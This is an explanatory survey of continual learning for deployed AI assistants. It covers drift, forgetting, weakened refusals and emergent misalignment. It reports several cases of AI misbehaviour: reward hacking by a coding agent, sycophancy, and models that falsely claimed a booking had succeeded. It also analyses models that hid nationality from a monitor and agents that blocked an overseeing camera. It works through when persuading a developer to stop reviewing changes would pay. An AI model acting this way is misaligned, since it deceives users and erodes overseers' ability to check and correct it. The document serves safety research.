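Keeping records helped much more than updating the weights. Adding GRPO gave a further 6.3 points when the prompt included failures, but only 2.2 when it included just successes, which is small compared with the variation between task orders. On the database tasks, which formed the longest stream (44 tasks), GRPO alone did about as well as the best set of records. This suggests that weight updates may match records as experience accumulates.

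Self-distillation was by far the best method in Fallah and colleagues' experiment, but here it did slightly worse than no learning. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that a teacher with extra information may skip steps that the student still needs. On the database tasks, models trained with self-distillation ran fewer queries before submitting an answer.

Keeping records caused a similar problem. The model spent less time looking up information it already had, but it also checked its database answers less often. Adding GRPO largely restored these checks without bringing back the unnecessary lookups in the other environments. Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't show that the checks caused the higher scores, but the pattern suggests that text and rewards are useful for different things. For example, a coding assistant can learn from text where a project keeps its settings, and learn from rewards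 to run the tests even when it is confident of the answer.

GRPO also learned from groups of 16 attempts at the same task, each made in a fresh copy of the environment and scored by an automatic grader, which a deployed assistant wouldn't have. Those attempts also gave the model more successful examples to store, so the experiment may overstate how much both methods would help an assistant that gets one attempt and an ambiguous reply.

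## Forgetting and behavioural drift under repeated updates

Updating an assistant's weights can change behaviour unrelated to the new training data, because that behaviour depends on the same weights. Months of training on Rust could make the assistant worse at Python and less likely to refuse harmful requests. Adding a record to its memory, by contrast, leaves older records unchanged.

In ordinary training, developers mix many kinds of tasks, so if an update damages one skill, later examples tend to repair it. A deployment stream may lack such examples, especially those that taught the assistant to refuse.

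How quickly small changes add up depends on whether they point in the same direction. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the old policy's outputs are to each weight. If 100 updates all add the same Δ, the divergence is 10,000 times that of a single update. If their directions are unrelated, it is only about 100 times as large. Users who consistently prefer agreeable answers would push the model in one direction, so the total could become large even if no single update had a noticeable effect.

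This drift can mean lost skills (the assistant writes worse Python), weakened safety training (it helps with a request it used to refuse) or a changed character (it starts flattering or deceiving people in unrelated conversations). Each needs its own measurement, because a model can keep its skills but stop refusing requests.

### Lost facts and skills

In a February 2026 talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan describes forgetting as less of a problem than it used to be, because large models have more capacity and developers can train small adapters or replay old data. But Chan notes that most current solutions, including adapters, handle a single step of learning rather than a long series.

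Long series of updates have gone badly so far. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained an adapter on each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next. After the last fact, they asked the model new questions about the first 19.

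When O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on data that repeated each fact in two fixed formats, it answered 1% of questions correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46%. They also tried self-distillation, giving the fact only to the teacher. Retention was 13% when the teacher wrote the practice answers and 27% to 31% when the student wrote its own.

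In a second experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others. Surprisingly, how well it retained the first fact depended on how it learned the later ten. It correctly answered 8% to 9% of the questions about the first fact if the ten came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% if they came as varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. The assistant's memory of facts it learned in February may therefore depend on how its developer trains it in March.

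Some of the forgotten knowledge was still in the weights. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact after repeated-statement training, but the statement of that fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained during training.

In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce forgetting by letting a 7-billion-parameter model choose which of its layers to update for each new passage of text. They trained these choices with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answering questions about the new passage and penalising it for getting worse on earlier ones. The updates themselves used ordinary next-word training.

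After training on 100 passages, the model that learned which layers to update answered 20.5% of questions about earlier passages correctly, compared with 1.3% for a version that updated its weights without choosing layers. Always updating the last ten layers gave 20.1%, so learning which layers to update hardly improved retention. All three did worse than the original model, which answered 28.2% correctly without training on any of the passages.

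### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Those experiments used supervised training or distillation to teach the model facts. Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. With GRPO and a simple reward for success, the model's older abilities hardly changed. When supervised training reached similar scores on the new task, the model lost much more of those abilities.

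They found that forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained policies, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

A curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network. The image network was trained to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Supervised training pushed it towards particular digits, even if it was already likely to give another correct one, while training with a reward gave credit for any correct digit. The network could therefore keep more of its existing behaviour when trained with a reward.

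Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because of the data it trains on. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The exact relationship between forgetting and KL divergence is less certain. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

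Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one new task at a time. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. The table shows the model's average accuracy across the five tasks, measured just after it learned each one and again at the end. It also shows the model's average on other benchmarks, where the original model scored 59.5%.

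| Training method | Just after each task | After all five tasks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

GRPO lost 11 points on the five tasks and supervised training lost 22, so reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but still a lot. The outcome also depends on the tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on successive tasks and found little forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the forgetting returned when supervised training replaced it. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests understated forgetting because they used older or narrower tasks.

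They also prove a bound on forgetting. If rewards on an old task vary by at most $B$ and answers have at most $H$ tokens, the expected reward on that task can change by no more than

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. For answers of 500 tokens scored from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.00001 guarantees a change of at most 0.05. With a divergence of 0.001 the limit is 0.5, which is hardly a guarantee. A small divergence on Rust prompts guarantees nothing about Python unless the two kinds of prompts are similar enough.

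### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes this result as the start of a growing literature. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested the effect of several rounds of fine-tuning. They used supervised learning to train two chat models on Python coding, German summarisation and science questions, in all six orders, and measured how often the models complied with 240 harmful requests.

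Compliance rose in every task order, on average from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B. The size of the increase varied widely with the order. Llama's final compliance ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% and was highest when science questions came last. As the first task, science questions raised its compliance to only 10.4%, so a task's effect depends on what the model has learned before it. Three rounds of training on Python alone also weakened refusals, which matters for assistants used only to write code.

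Llama's refusal rate on a difficult set of harmless requests that sound dangerous also fell, from 72.4% to 12.3%. The model had therefore become less inclined to refuse in general, which was an improvement for harmless requests.

The reason harmless data has this effect is still uncertain. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites evidence that further training moves a model back towards its pre-training, which used far more data than its safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts the internal routing that triggers a refusal. Such disruption could also explain why safety training is often recoverable.

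Evidence on reinforcement learning is more mixed. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models kept their safety guardrails when they learned from automatically checked answers under a KL constraint, although it cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning eroded them. Its proof that safety need not decline assumes that the reward is statistically independent of safety. This assumption is plausible for mathematics problems but fails when a user rewards an assistant for helping with a dubious request.

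### A changed character

Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user could also give malicious advice and act deceptively (recounted in *Follow the Gradient*, 2026). Training on secure code, or on insecure code for an educational purpose, did not have this effect. The models therefore seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, as well as how to write it.

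Betley and colleagues used supervised training, but reinforcement learning can produce the same result. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training models with a grader that rewarded bad advice made them broadly misaligned. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which GRPO, after a short warm-up to get it started, caused stronger misalignment than supervised training on the same number of samples. So although reinforcement learning seems to preserve skills better than supervised training, it doesn't necessarily preserve character better.

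Recent results cast doubt on how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended on seemingly minor features of the data. A few good examples appeared to repair the models almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. After removing those differences, the researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores change substantially with the choice of judge, and that the usual test can't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It therefore compares each model with a version trained on matched harmless data and reports eight kinds of misbehaviour separately from refusals and ability. The cause of emergent misalignment is still disputed.

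A model's character can also change without any bad examples. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. With supervised training, where each cycle started again from the original model, the traits usually stayed the same or faded. In one set of 270 trials, which used documents instead of conversations, the traits grew in only 12.

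The result was different with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Roe and colleagues simulated users who always preferred the latest model's answers to the original model's, and started each training cycle from the latest weights. Optimism and mysticism grew in many runs, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers often remained fairly coherent. When they started each cycle from the original model instead, this growth mostly disappeared. Real users would probably stop preferring an extreme personality eventually, but they might reward flattery for a long time before that.

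### Why the reference has to stay fixed

The most direct remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\theta) = \bar r(\pi_\theta) - c\,\mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward, $h$ is a history and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference scores at least 0, because it has no penalty. A policy that scores at least as well as the reference can't have a penalty above 1, so its average divergence is at most 1/$c$, no matter how many updates produced it.

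This overall limit disappears if the developer replaces the reference with the latest model after each training cycle. For a single choice with reward $r(a)$ for action $a$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/c}$$

With a moving reference, each cycle multiplies by the same factor again. After $K$ cycles the result is

$$\pi_K(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{K r(a)/c}$$

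which is what a single cycle would give with a penalty only 1/$K$ as strong. Suppose an assistant flatters its user half the time, flattery earns a reward of 1, a neutral answer earns 0, and $c = 10$:

| Training cycles | Flattery with a fixed reference | Flattery with a moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 50 | 52.5% | 99.3% |

With the moving reference, each cycle changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most about 0.00125, yet by the end the assistant almost always flatters. Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments also used a moving reference, since each cycle penalised divergence from its starting checkpoint. Returning to the original model reset both the starting weights and the reference, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

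A fixed reference limits useful changes as strictly as it limits drift. If the choice were between two ways of running tests, the assistant would still choose the better one only 52.5% of the time. A weaker penalty would allow more learning but also more drift.

An average over recent histories can also hide rare failures. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the policy's divergence on those requests is 5, they add only 0.0005 to the average. Luo and colleagues found that a penalty measured on the current task slowed learning without reliably preventing forgetting.

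Their own method, CPO, needs no old data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises later changes to them, on the theory that these weights matter most for what the model has just learned. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, compared with 67.3% for CPO. But CPO needs to know when a task ends, and task endings aren't marked in a deployment stream. It also measures movement from the previous task's weights, so the reference point changes with each task. CPO was tested on five tasks, which is too few to show whether this causes trouble in a long deployment.

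### Replaying earlier training

Replaying old examples gives the model some practice in behaviour that is absent from the stream. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 stored examples to the 5,000 in each task. The stored examples were 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that sounded suspicious. They compared two ways of training on these requests. One used suitable answers, and the other used distillation, which trains the model to match the token probabilities of the original model, a fixed reference.

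The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with and the percentage of difficult harmless requests it refused. The figures are averages over three of the six task orders.

| Protection | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, harmless refused | Llama, harmful | Llama, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| None | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
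| Suitable answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Distillation largely preserved the original behaviour, including its faults, so Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests. Training on suitable answers made Mistral much safer but also far more likely to refuse harmless requests. Scores on the three new tasks hardly differed between methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the increase in refusals. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples reduced Mistral's unnecessary refusals by 11 to 15 points, while compliance with harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points.

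Replay also requires suitable data. A developer can keep safety examples, but storing users' past work may violate their privacy. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows that text generated by the original model can substitute for its training data. A replay buffer of recent experience, like the one in CLaaS, doesn't by itself replay anything from before deployment.

Regular retraining on character data applies the same idea to a model's personality. A developer could pause the updates each night and train the assistant on examples of honest and considerate behaviour. Some evidence suggests this would work. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless samples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, although *An Emergent Mirage* suggests that quick recoveries may partly reflect the form of the data. OpenAI also reported in 2026 that training beneficial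 behaviour in one domain improved models' alignment in unrelated domains and made them harder to steer towards bad behaviour.

Character training takes computing time, and because it also updates the weights, it can cause drift of its own. *Side Effects of Character Training* tests models on both the values they were meant to learn and other sets of values, to measure unintended changes. Most of the models acquired the intended traits. Nobody has shown what happens after hundreds of nights of alternating between training on users' rewards and training on character data.

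### Updates that a developer can undo

If a developer trains only an adapter, removing it restores the original model exactly. But this removes everything useful the assistant has learned, unless the developer has saved earlier versions of the adapter. Training only an adapter also doesn't prevent drift while the adapter is in use. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models lost their refusals when trained with adapters, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that even the smallest possible adapter can cause emergent misalignment. In one experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, adapters learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

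Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, found a way to limit how far each weight can ever move. Developers often release models in a 4-bit format, which stores each weight as one of 16 codes with a shared scale. Suppose the nearest values this format can represent are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 then rounds to 0.2, so the model can use the space inside this interval, or cell, without changing the stored code. The method sets each weight to

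$$w_i = \hat w_i + M_i \tanh(u_i)$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the released value, $M_i$ is the room available in the cell and $u_i$ is the part that training changes. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no number of updates can push the weight out of its cell. Rounding the updated weights gives back the released file exactly, and the developer can remove the update by subtracting it.

The running model still behaves differently from the released one, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that earlier safety tests apply to it. Limiting the weights doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. When the researchers forced an update from a failed training run into the cells, every weight stayed within its limit. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.1 million, while a working model's was in the tens.

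The cells also don't prevent forgetting by themselves. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first task, and replay raised this to 84.8%. New learning became harder as the cells filled up. In a series of six tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, recall of a newly learned task fell from 76% for the first to 38% for the last, even though the developers made room after every second task by rounding the updated weights to a new file. Each such file is a new release, so the original stays unchanged only until more room is needed. Liu and colleagues used supervised training to write facts into the cells, and no one has yet tested whether reinforcement learning could use the same space to change behaviour.

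## What a learner without episode ends is rewarded for

Limiting how far a model can drift doesn't change which behaviour its rewards favour. If a reward has a flaw, the model may learn to raise the reward without doing what it was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Cursor's coding agent Composer, which learns from live use, has done this at least twice.

### Two flaws in Composer's reward

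Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing.

Discarding examples can bias what a model learns. When Composer made a proper attempt at a hard task and failed, the update made that attempt less likely and every alternative slightly more likely, including a broken call. Broken calls were discarded, so no update made them less likely. Jackson and colleagues fixed this flaw by counting broken calls as negative examples. Episodic training can have the same flaw. For example, discarding attempts whose sandbox failed to start is safe only if the model can't cause the failure.

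The other flaw was in the reward for edits. Composer couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and Composer edited less and less. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. Cursor Tab can also avoid a penalty by doing nothing, but that is often what the programmer wants, whereas Composer's users have asked it to do a piece of work.

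Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects reactions and turns them into rewards. They say hacking is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but in live use each hack helps show the company a flaw to fix.

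Cursor's experience only partly supports this. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions because a statistic fell, and a simulation can track statistics too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two hacks in simulated tasks that required the model to rebuild deleted features. In one, the model found a leftover type-checking cache and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. No users were involved, and Cursor found both hacks with the help of automated monitoring tools.

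Jackson and colleagues also state that the argument holds only if the reward captures what users really want. Users can't report faults they don't notice, and they may reward faults they enjoy.

### When users reward the fault

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

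The usual tests before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' positive reactions. By Sunday, two days after the full release, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

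Real use quickly exposed the fault, as Jackson and colleagues would predict, but the ratings and the user trial had been misleading. An online learner that relied on the same ratings would have kept becoming more flattering until somebody looked at other evidence.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced more extreme results with simulated users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling.

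In another setting, users asked for support with harmful plans such as taking drugs. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A policy that can tell users apart would be expected to do this, because bad advice to the 2% raises their ratings without lowering anyone else's.

The remedies worked poorly. When Williams and colleagues mixed in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour hardly declined, although scores on standard tests improved. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model began subtly discouraging users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

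Language models played all the users in these experiments, and some were designed to give ratings that the model being trained could exploit. The results therefore show what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real people give them.

Later research complicates the idea that user ratings cause flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models after each training stage. After supervised training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after training on preferences. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

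These results concern fixed collections of preferences, not live ratings from the people a model is flattering. They are also compatible with *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. For example, if 60% of a model's answers flatter the user but 75% of its best-rated answers do, training towards the best-rated answers increases flattery, which wouldn't happen if the two shares were equal. Some preference data has this bias. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that preference datasets favour answers that protect the user's self-image.

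In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could help with flattery that people come to regret. Suppose a flattering answer earns 0.2 extra now but lowers every later reward by 0.05, because the user trusts the model less. A learner with a discount factor γ above 0.8 per turn would get a higher discounted return by avoiding the flattery. But counting later rewards also gives the model an incentive to change the user in ways that raise those rewards.

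### When influencing a user pays

Suppose the coding assistant can spend a turn persuading its developer to stop reviewing changes so closely. The conversation annoys the developer and costs the assistant a reward of 1. Afterwards the developer accepts more changes, which adds 0.1 to every later reward. The total effect on the assistant's discounted return is

$$-1 + 0.1\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = -1 + \frac{0.1\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

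This is positive when γ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91:

| Discount factor per turn | Later gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | +0.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | +8.9 |

When the objective is average reward, exerting the influence is always worthwhile, even if the one-time loss of reward is a million. That loss vanishes from the long-run average, as with the deleted database, while the gain of 0.1 per turn remains.

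An episode limits the gain, whatever the discount factor. If the trainer stops counting rewards five turns after the persuasion, the assistant gains at most 0.5 and loses 1. If it counts them for 50 turns without discounting, the assistant gains 5, so long episodes can create the same incentive. But training never credits an action with anything that happens after its episode ends, whereas an eligibility trace has no such cutoff.

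The trace decay β still limits what training reinforces. Without a critic, β plays the role of γ in the table, so at β = 0.9 the average update makes the persuasion less likely, even if the stated objective is average reward. The bias of a short trace makes it harder for the assistant to learn from the March conflict, but here it gives some protection against reinforcing the persuasion.

A critic removes that protection. With γ = 0.95, future reward is 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 higher when the developer has stopped checking. Once the critic has learned this, the temporal-difference error after the persuasion is −1 + 0.95 × 2 = 0.9, so the assistant gets credit immediately, even if its trace covers only the latest action. Anyone who trains the assistant with a critic therefore has to limit γ as well as the trace.

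Nor does a low discount factor protect against cheap influence. If the cost is $c$ and the gain per later turn is $g$, influence pays whenever

$$\gamma > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

With a gain of 0.1, the threshold for γ falls from 0.91 to 0.5 if the reward given up falls from 1 to 0.1. If the learner gives up no reward to gain influence, doing so increases its discounted return at any γ above zero.

The rewards also don't distinguish harmful influence from help. Teaching the developer to write clearer requests might use up a turn and raise every later reward by the same 0.1. A discount factor that removes the incentive to manipulate also removes the incentive for this kind of teaching.

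Whether a learner would discover such a strategy depends on how much noise hides its effect. If rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, their discounted sum at γ = 0.95 has a standard deviation of about 1.6. The net gain of 0.9 would then be detectable after roughly 25 occasions with the persuasion and 25 without. One developer might take years to produce that many occasions, but an assistant whose weights are shared across users could collect them in a day.

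No language-model experiment has yet confirmed that longer horizons make manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attribute this to their optimisation method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. The methods for stabilising streaming updates could therefore make manipulation easier to learn.

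### Incentives that a short-sighted learner doesn't see

Behdin and colleagues list a system's influence on its own future data as a reason to keep learning after deployment. For example, a recommender that keeps suggesting the same kind of content changes what its users like. This influence also means that a recommender could improve its score by making users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies such incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learning algorithm wouldn't discover it even with ample experience, and revealed otherwise, although a learner may still fail to act on a revealed incentive.

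The simplest test by Krueger and colleagues resembles the influence example. At each step the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return for any γ above 0.5. They set γ to 0, which should hide the incentive to cooperate. When the agents were trained with REINFORCE alone, the incentive stayed hidden and they learned to defect.

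The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They ranked the learners by their latest reward, which tended to be higher for those that had cooperated one step earlier. Copying therefore spread cooperation through the population, even though each learner's own updates pushed against it. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

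Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even without an outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to get a high reward when it cooperates and wrongly credits the current action instead of the earlier one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site in which reading an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak learners can't exploit such an incentive.

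### Choosing checkpoints by what users do later

A company can create a similar outer loop around a language model. Suppose it trains the coding assistant with γ = 0, then compares two checkpoints and keeps the one whose users are more active a month later. No gradient credits an action with a later reward, but the comparison still favors checkpoints that make users more active over time. Companies already do parts of this. Cursor has compared versions of Composer by how many of their edits remain in the code, and OpenAI looks at usage patterns in its trials.

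How strong is this pressure? Suppose the two checkpoints differ at random in their tendency to influence users, with a standard deviation of $s$ around the version they came from. The tendency has a correlation of 0.1 with the user metric, and the winner becomes the starting point for the next round. Each choice then moves the tendency by about 0.056$s$ on average:

| Rounds of selection | Movement due to selection | Typical random drift |
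|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6$s$ | 10$s$ |
| 1,000 | 56$s$ | 32$s$ |

Selection eventually dominates because its changes all go in the same direction. But a company that waits a month for each result would need 83 years for 1,000 rounds. At Composer's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, it would need about seven months, but a five-hour comparison can't measure what users do a month later. Ordinary training would also keep penalising any influence that lowers immediate reward. Short-horizon training therefore removes most of the pressure towards influence that works slowly and sacrifices immediate reward. Influence that works quickly and sacrifices little reward could still spread through selection.

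Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, similarly expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient updates in many cases. But Carlsmith warns against assuming that the "intuitive episode", the convenient unit a developer calls an episode, such as one chat, is also the "incentivized episode". The incentivized episode is the stretch of time over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Determining its length requires examining the whole training process, including how developers select checkpoints.

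For training that runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no update can depend on anything later. A deployed learner has no final update, so this limit grows for as long as it runs. Carlsmith points out that editing old rewards can extend the episode by accident. If a developer lowered the February reward for the settings file after the March conflict, credit would be more accurate, but the assistant could gain from influencing how people later judge its old work.

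Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner benefits from its influence. A company could do something similar by sending each of a user's requests to a randomly chosen checkpoint. In the simple tests, context swapping mostly restored short-sighted behaviour, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting. It didn't work well on the simulated news site. Assigning requests randomly would also stop a company from noticing which checkpoint's users had learned to write better requests.

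### Replacing later rewards with a reviewer's judgement

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a way to train for long tasks without rewarding an action for its actual later effects. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, chooses each action to maximise

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer, which can be a person or another model, looks ahead so that the learner doesn't have to. Optimisation itself uses γ = 0.

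This could separate actions that lead to the same later rewards. In the influence example, teaching the developer and discouraging reviews both lower the immediate reward by 1 and add 0.1 to the reward on each later turn. An overseer could give teaching an approval of 2, for an immediate total of +1, and give the manipulation an approval of 0, for a total of −1. But the overseer can't be the developer whose judgement the assistant is trying to change.

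Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for making them thorough. Ordinary training led to simple tests that made the second step trivial. This earned a higher measured reward, but MONA produced code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

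In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, performance fell sharply with ordinary training but hardly changed with MONA. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

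The third setting was a small grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task after one box, but the agent could block its view and push in another. Agents that optimised over more steps learned to block the camera, while a one-step agent with good approval pushed in a single box. With noisy approval, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but even when the noise was substantial, they performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

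MONA's protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried judging each summary by passing it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and checking the result. The model again learned to encode nationality in the summary, this time for the frozen copy to use.

This restriction conflicts with the main purpose of learning from an unending stream. Under MONA, a reviewer would judge the February settings file by how sensible it looked in February, and the March conflict could not change the reward for it. The reviewer might learn from the conflict and judge the next shared file more harshly. Outcomes would then affect the assistant's reward indirectly, but only if the reviewer understood them.

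MONA therefore performs worse whenever good strategies look bad to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played and which baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. They consider MONA probably unnecessary for the models of early 2025 and recommend better monitoring first. They intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.

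A compromise is to count the next $M$ rewards and use approval for everything after that. Unlike a discount factor, this cutoff gives later rewards no direct weight. In the influence example without discounting, manipulation wouldn't be worthwhile until $M$ exceeded 10. In the grid world, a larger $M$ tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

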